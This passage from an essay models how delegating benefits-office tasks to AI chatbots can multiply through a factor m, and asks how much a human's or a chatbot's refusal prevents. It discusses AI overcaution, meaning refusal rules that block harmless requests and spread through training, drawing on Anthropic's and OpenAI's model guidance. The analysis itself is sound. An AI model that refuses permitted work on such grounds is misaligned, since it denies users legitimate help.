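Whitman and Rizzo quote Colin Camerer and colleagues, who accept that modest policies can start slippery slopes. Camerer's group recommends considering how much a policy makes later ones more or less attractive, instead of avoiding change altogether. For delegation, that means estimating how many further delegations one act causes.

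Suppose each delegation causes, on average, *m* others that would not otherwise have happened. The letter then causes *m* delegations, those cause *m* × *m*, and so on. The total *T*, including the letter, is

*T* = 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …

Multiplying the series by *m* gives the same series without its first term, so *mT* = *T* − 1. Therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *m*).

This holds if *m* is below 1. The total is 1.25 when *m* is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.5, and 5 when it is 0.8.

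The multiplier matters when some of the later delegations are much worse than the first. If every letter does a penny's worth of harm by confusing claimants, an *m* of 0.5 raises the total to two pence, which is still trivial. But at the same *m*, the letter leads to one further delegation on average. If one in 100 of those is a decision system that does £1 million of harm, the letter's expected indirect harm is £10,000.

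When *m* is 1, each round of delegations is as large as the last, so the total grows without limit. When *m* is 1.2, each round is 20% larger, and after ten rounds one letter has led to about 31 further delegations.

Such growth cannot continue forever, because an office has a limited number of tasks. Suppose each delegation would lead to 1.5 others in an office that had delegated nothing. Once the office has delegated a third of its tasks, a third of those further delegations can no longer happen, because software already does the tasks. *m* falls to 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, and each later round is smaller than the one before. An epidemic also slows as the virus runs out of people to infect.

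A high *m* can even make a single refusal less important. If any letter written with a chatbot could start a process that continues until the office has automated most of what it can, a colleague's letter could start it too. The officer might delay the process by a few days if she refuses to write the first one that way, but she would barely change where it ends.

### Delegations that would have happened anyway

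Some delegations that follow the letter would have happened later without it. Suppose chatbot letters lead an office to automate its decisions in 2028 instead of 2031. At 10,000 claims a month, software then decides 360,000 claims that officers would have decided. From 2031, the letters no longer affect who decides. A researcher who stopped counting in 2030 could mistake this for a permanent change. If *m* appears to be 0.5 but 60% of the further delegations would have happened later anyway, the lasting *m* is 0.2, and the total falls from 2 to 1.25.

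Timing can still matter. Claimants have to live with the decisions made in those three years, and the assessors may have left by 2031. If a new law then requires a person to decide every refusal, an office that automated in 2028 will find it harder to comply than one that still has its assessors.

Someone else may also carry out the act that a person or a chatbot refuses. If this happens with the same consequences in a share *s* of cases, refusing one act prevents, on average,

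(1 − *s*)/(1 − *m*)

acts. The table gives the results for several values.

| Share done by someone else | *m* = 0.2 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| *s* = 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 2.5 |
| *s* = 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.9, refusing prevents a fifth of an act. Refusing prevents more than one act only if *m* is larger than *s*.

The size of *s* depends on who refuses. If the officer decides to write the letter herself, nobody else is likely to ask a chatbot for it, so *s* is close to zero. If a chatbot refuses to write it, she can open another one, so *s* may be close to one.

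### How to estimate the multiplier

No published study appears to estimate *m*. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) addresses a similar question using data from Microsoft's rollout of two AI systems that write software. Engineers had up to 54% higher odds of trying one of the systems, Copilot CLI, for the first time if at least a quarter of the people they regularly exchanged code reviews with had used it in the previous two weeks than if no coworkers had. For someone with a 10% chance of trying it, 54% higher odds would mean a chance of about 15%. Engineers whose colleagues used it were also more likely to keep using it.

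But engineers who review each other's code probably do similar work and may have heard about the system from the same manager, so their colleagues' use may not have been the cause. The figure also covers only first use, not the number of tasks engineers later delegated.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment on access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. The experiment also tested whether the effects differed for workers whose close colleagues were more likely to have access. Even in the group whose colleagues had more access, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average, and many workers had just one such colleague, so the experiment may have been unable to detect effects on whole teams.

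To estimate *m*, researchers could recruit 300 benefits offices that don't yet use AI, randomly choose 150 of them, and ask one officer in each of those 150 to draft her letters with a chatbot. They would then count every task that anyone in the 300 offices delegated to AI, including tasks unrelated to letters.

Suppose the chosen officers delegate 30,000 letters in a year because the researchers asked them to, and the chosen offices together delegate 48,000 more tasks than the other offices. Each requested letter then accounts for 1.6 delegations, including itself, so *m* is 1 − 1/1.6, or about 0.38. Better models could not explain the difference, since both groups would have them.

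The researchers would have to keep counting for several years, because if the other offices caught up, the letters would only have sped up delegation that was coming anyway. They could also withdraw the chatbot from half of the chosen officers and see which offices returned to their old ways of working. They should count letters, sorting and decisions separately, because an average *m* would not distinguish a letter that leads to more letters from one that leads to automatic refusals. The offices would have to be far enough apart not to copy one another.

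### One request, one decision and one rule

The value of *m* also depends on who sees the act. When one officer privately asks for a draft, her request can affect almost no later choices except her own. But if an agency publishes its decision to let software handle heating grants, other agencies can cite the decision and suppliers can advertise it, so its *m* is probably much larger.

If the agency refuses, nobody else will automate its grants, but another agency may publish the same kind of decision and set the same example. If *m* is 0.5 and there is a 90% chance of that happening, the refusal prevents 1.1 delegations on average, the agency's own plus a tenth of the one that would have followed.

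A rule in a widely used AI model works like a default for millions of people. Suppose a developer makes its model refuse to recommend decisions on benefit claims, and officers would otherwise have made a million such requests a month. Suppose also that *m* is 0.2 and that officers take 90% of the refused requests to another system. Applying the formula for a single refusal to each of the million requests would overstate the rule's effect, because the million already includes requests that earlier ones led to.

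Without the rule, 800,000 requests a month arise independently and lead to 200,000 more. With the rule, 720,000 of the independent requests go to other systems. Each request that goes ahead leads to 0.18 others instead of 0.2, because officers give up a tenth of those too. The total is about 878,000, so the rule prevents about 122,000 requests a month. Roughly 100,000 of these would disappear even if *m* were zero.

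The developer's choice therefore matters mainly because it applies to so many requests. Mistakes in that choice matter for the same reason, since a rule that wrongly refuses one harmless request will wrongly refuse every request like it.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic considers its responses "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending a message and look for the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the potential harm is small or the task is very useful to everyone else. Anthropic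 adds that thinking this way can help when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

The exercise adds up the effects of one response across many users, but an indirect effect also depends on what those users delegate next. Anthropic's guidance on reliance is more relevant here. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it, and wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI is reliable. However, an office could lose its ability to decide claims even if every officer in it endorsed her own reliance.

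Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, which have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials. Claude should think of itself as one or more of these "many hands" and refuse even if Anthropic asks. A model that does the work of thousands may be harder to replace than one soldier, so its refusal could prevent much more. The principle would not cover a benefits office that lawfully automates its claims processing, because nobody is seizing power.

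OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Beyond such limits, the models should generally follow the instructions of developers and users. For example, a model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first saying that the plan needs an ethical justification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

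On this approach, a model would probably draft the officer's letter whatever it might lead to, and any limit on later delegations would have to come from the office or the law. This keeps a private company from deciding how much a public office may automate. But each office sees mainly its own case, while the developer may be able to see similar requests from thousands of offices.

### When refusal starts the slide

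Volokh points out that a slope can seem slippery in both directions. If a chatbot refuses to draft a letter, the officer may turn to a less careful system. If each letter does *r* times as much harm there, the refusal increases the total harm when *s* × *r* is greater than 1. With *s* at 0.9, the other system would have to be more than about 11% more harmful. The officer may also keep using that system for later tasks that the first chatbot would have handled better.

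Refusals can also lead to more refusals. A developer that won't let its model draft benefit letters, because they might lead to automatic decisions, may find it hard to explain why the model drafts tax letters. Refusals could also spread through training, since Anthropic says that training a model to behave in a quite narrow way often has broad effects. For example, a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics might teach it to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs, even in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

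Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because it can deny people useful information or support and weaken the case that an AI model can be both safe and helpful. Claude doesn't need to act as the last line of defence against misuse, since Anthropic and the companies that build on Claude can have their own safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a helpful model, but the point about training applies to any developer that writes a narrow rule. Relying on other safeguards is sensible only if they exist and people don't all assume that someone else has done the checking.

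Needless refusals are probably easier to reverse than needless delegations. A user notices immediately when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, and she can complain or leave, but few users complain that a system has made them too reliant on it. Competition is therefore more likely to correct excessive refusal than excessive delegation. OpenAI expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive in an open market. However, competition could also push a developer to abandon a justified refusal.

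Developers can also limit reliance without refusing to help. In Oberman's model, an outside cap on an adviser's influence limits how much control a person can lose, and clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. In one worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval has an incentive to build reliance over 16 exchanges but not over 15. Neither measure restores control the person has already lost.

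A developer of benefits software could require officers to enter their own decision before they see the software's recommendation. Officers would keep practising, and because they would still get help, they would have less reason to switch to another system. But an officer in a hurry could enter whatever she expected the software to recommend.
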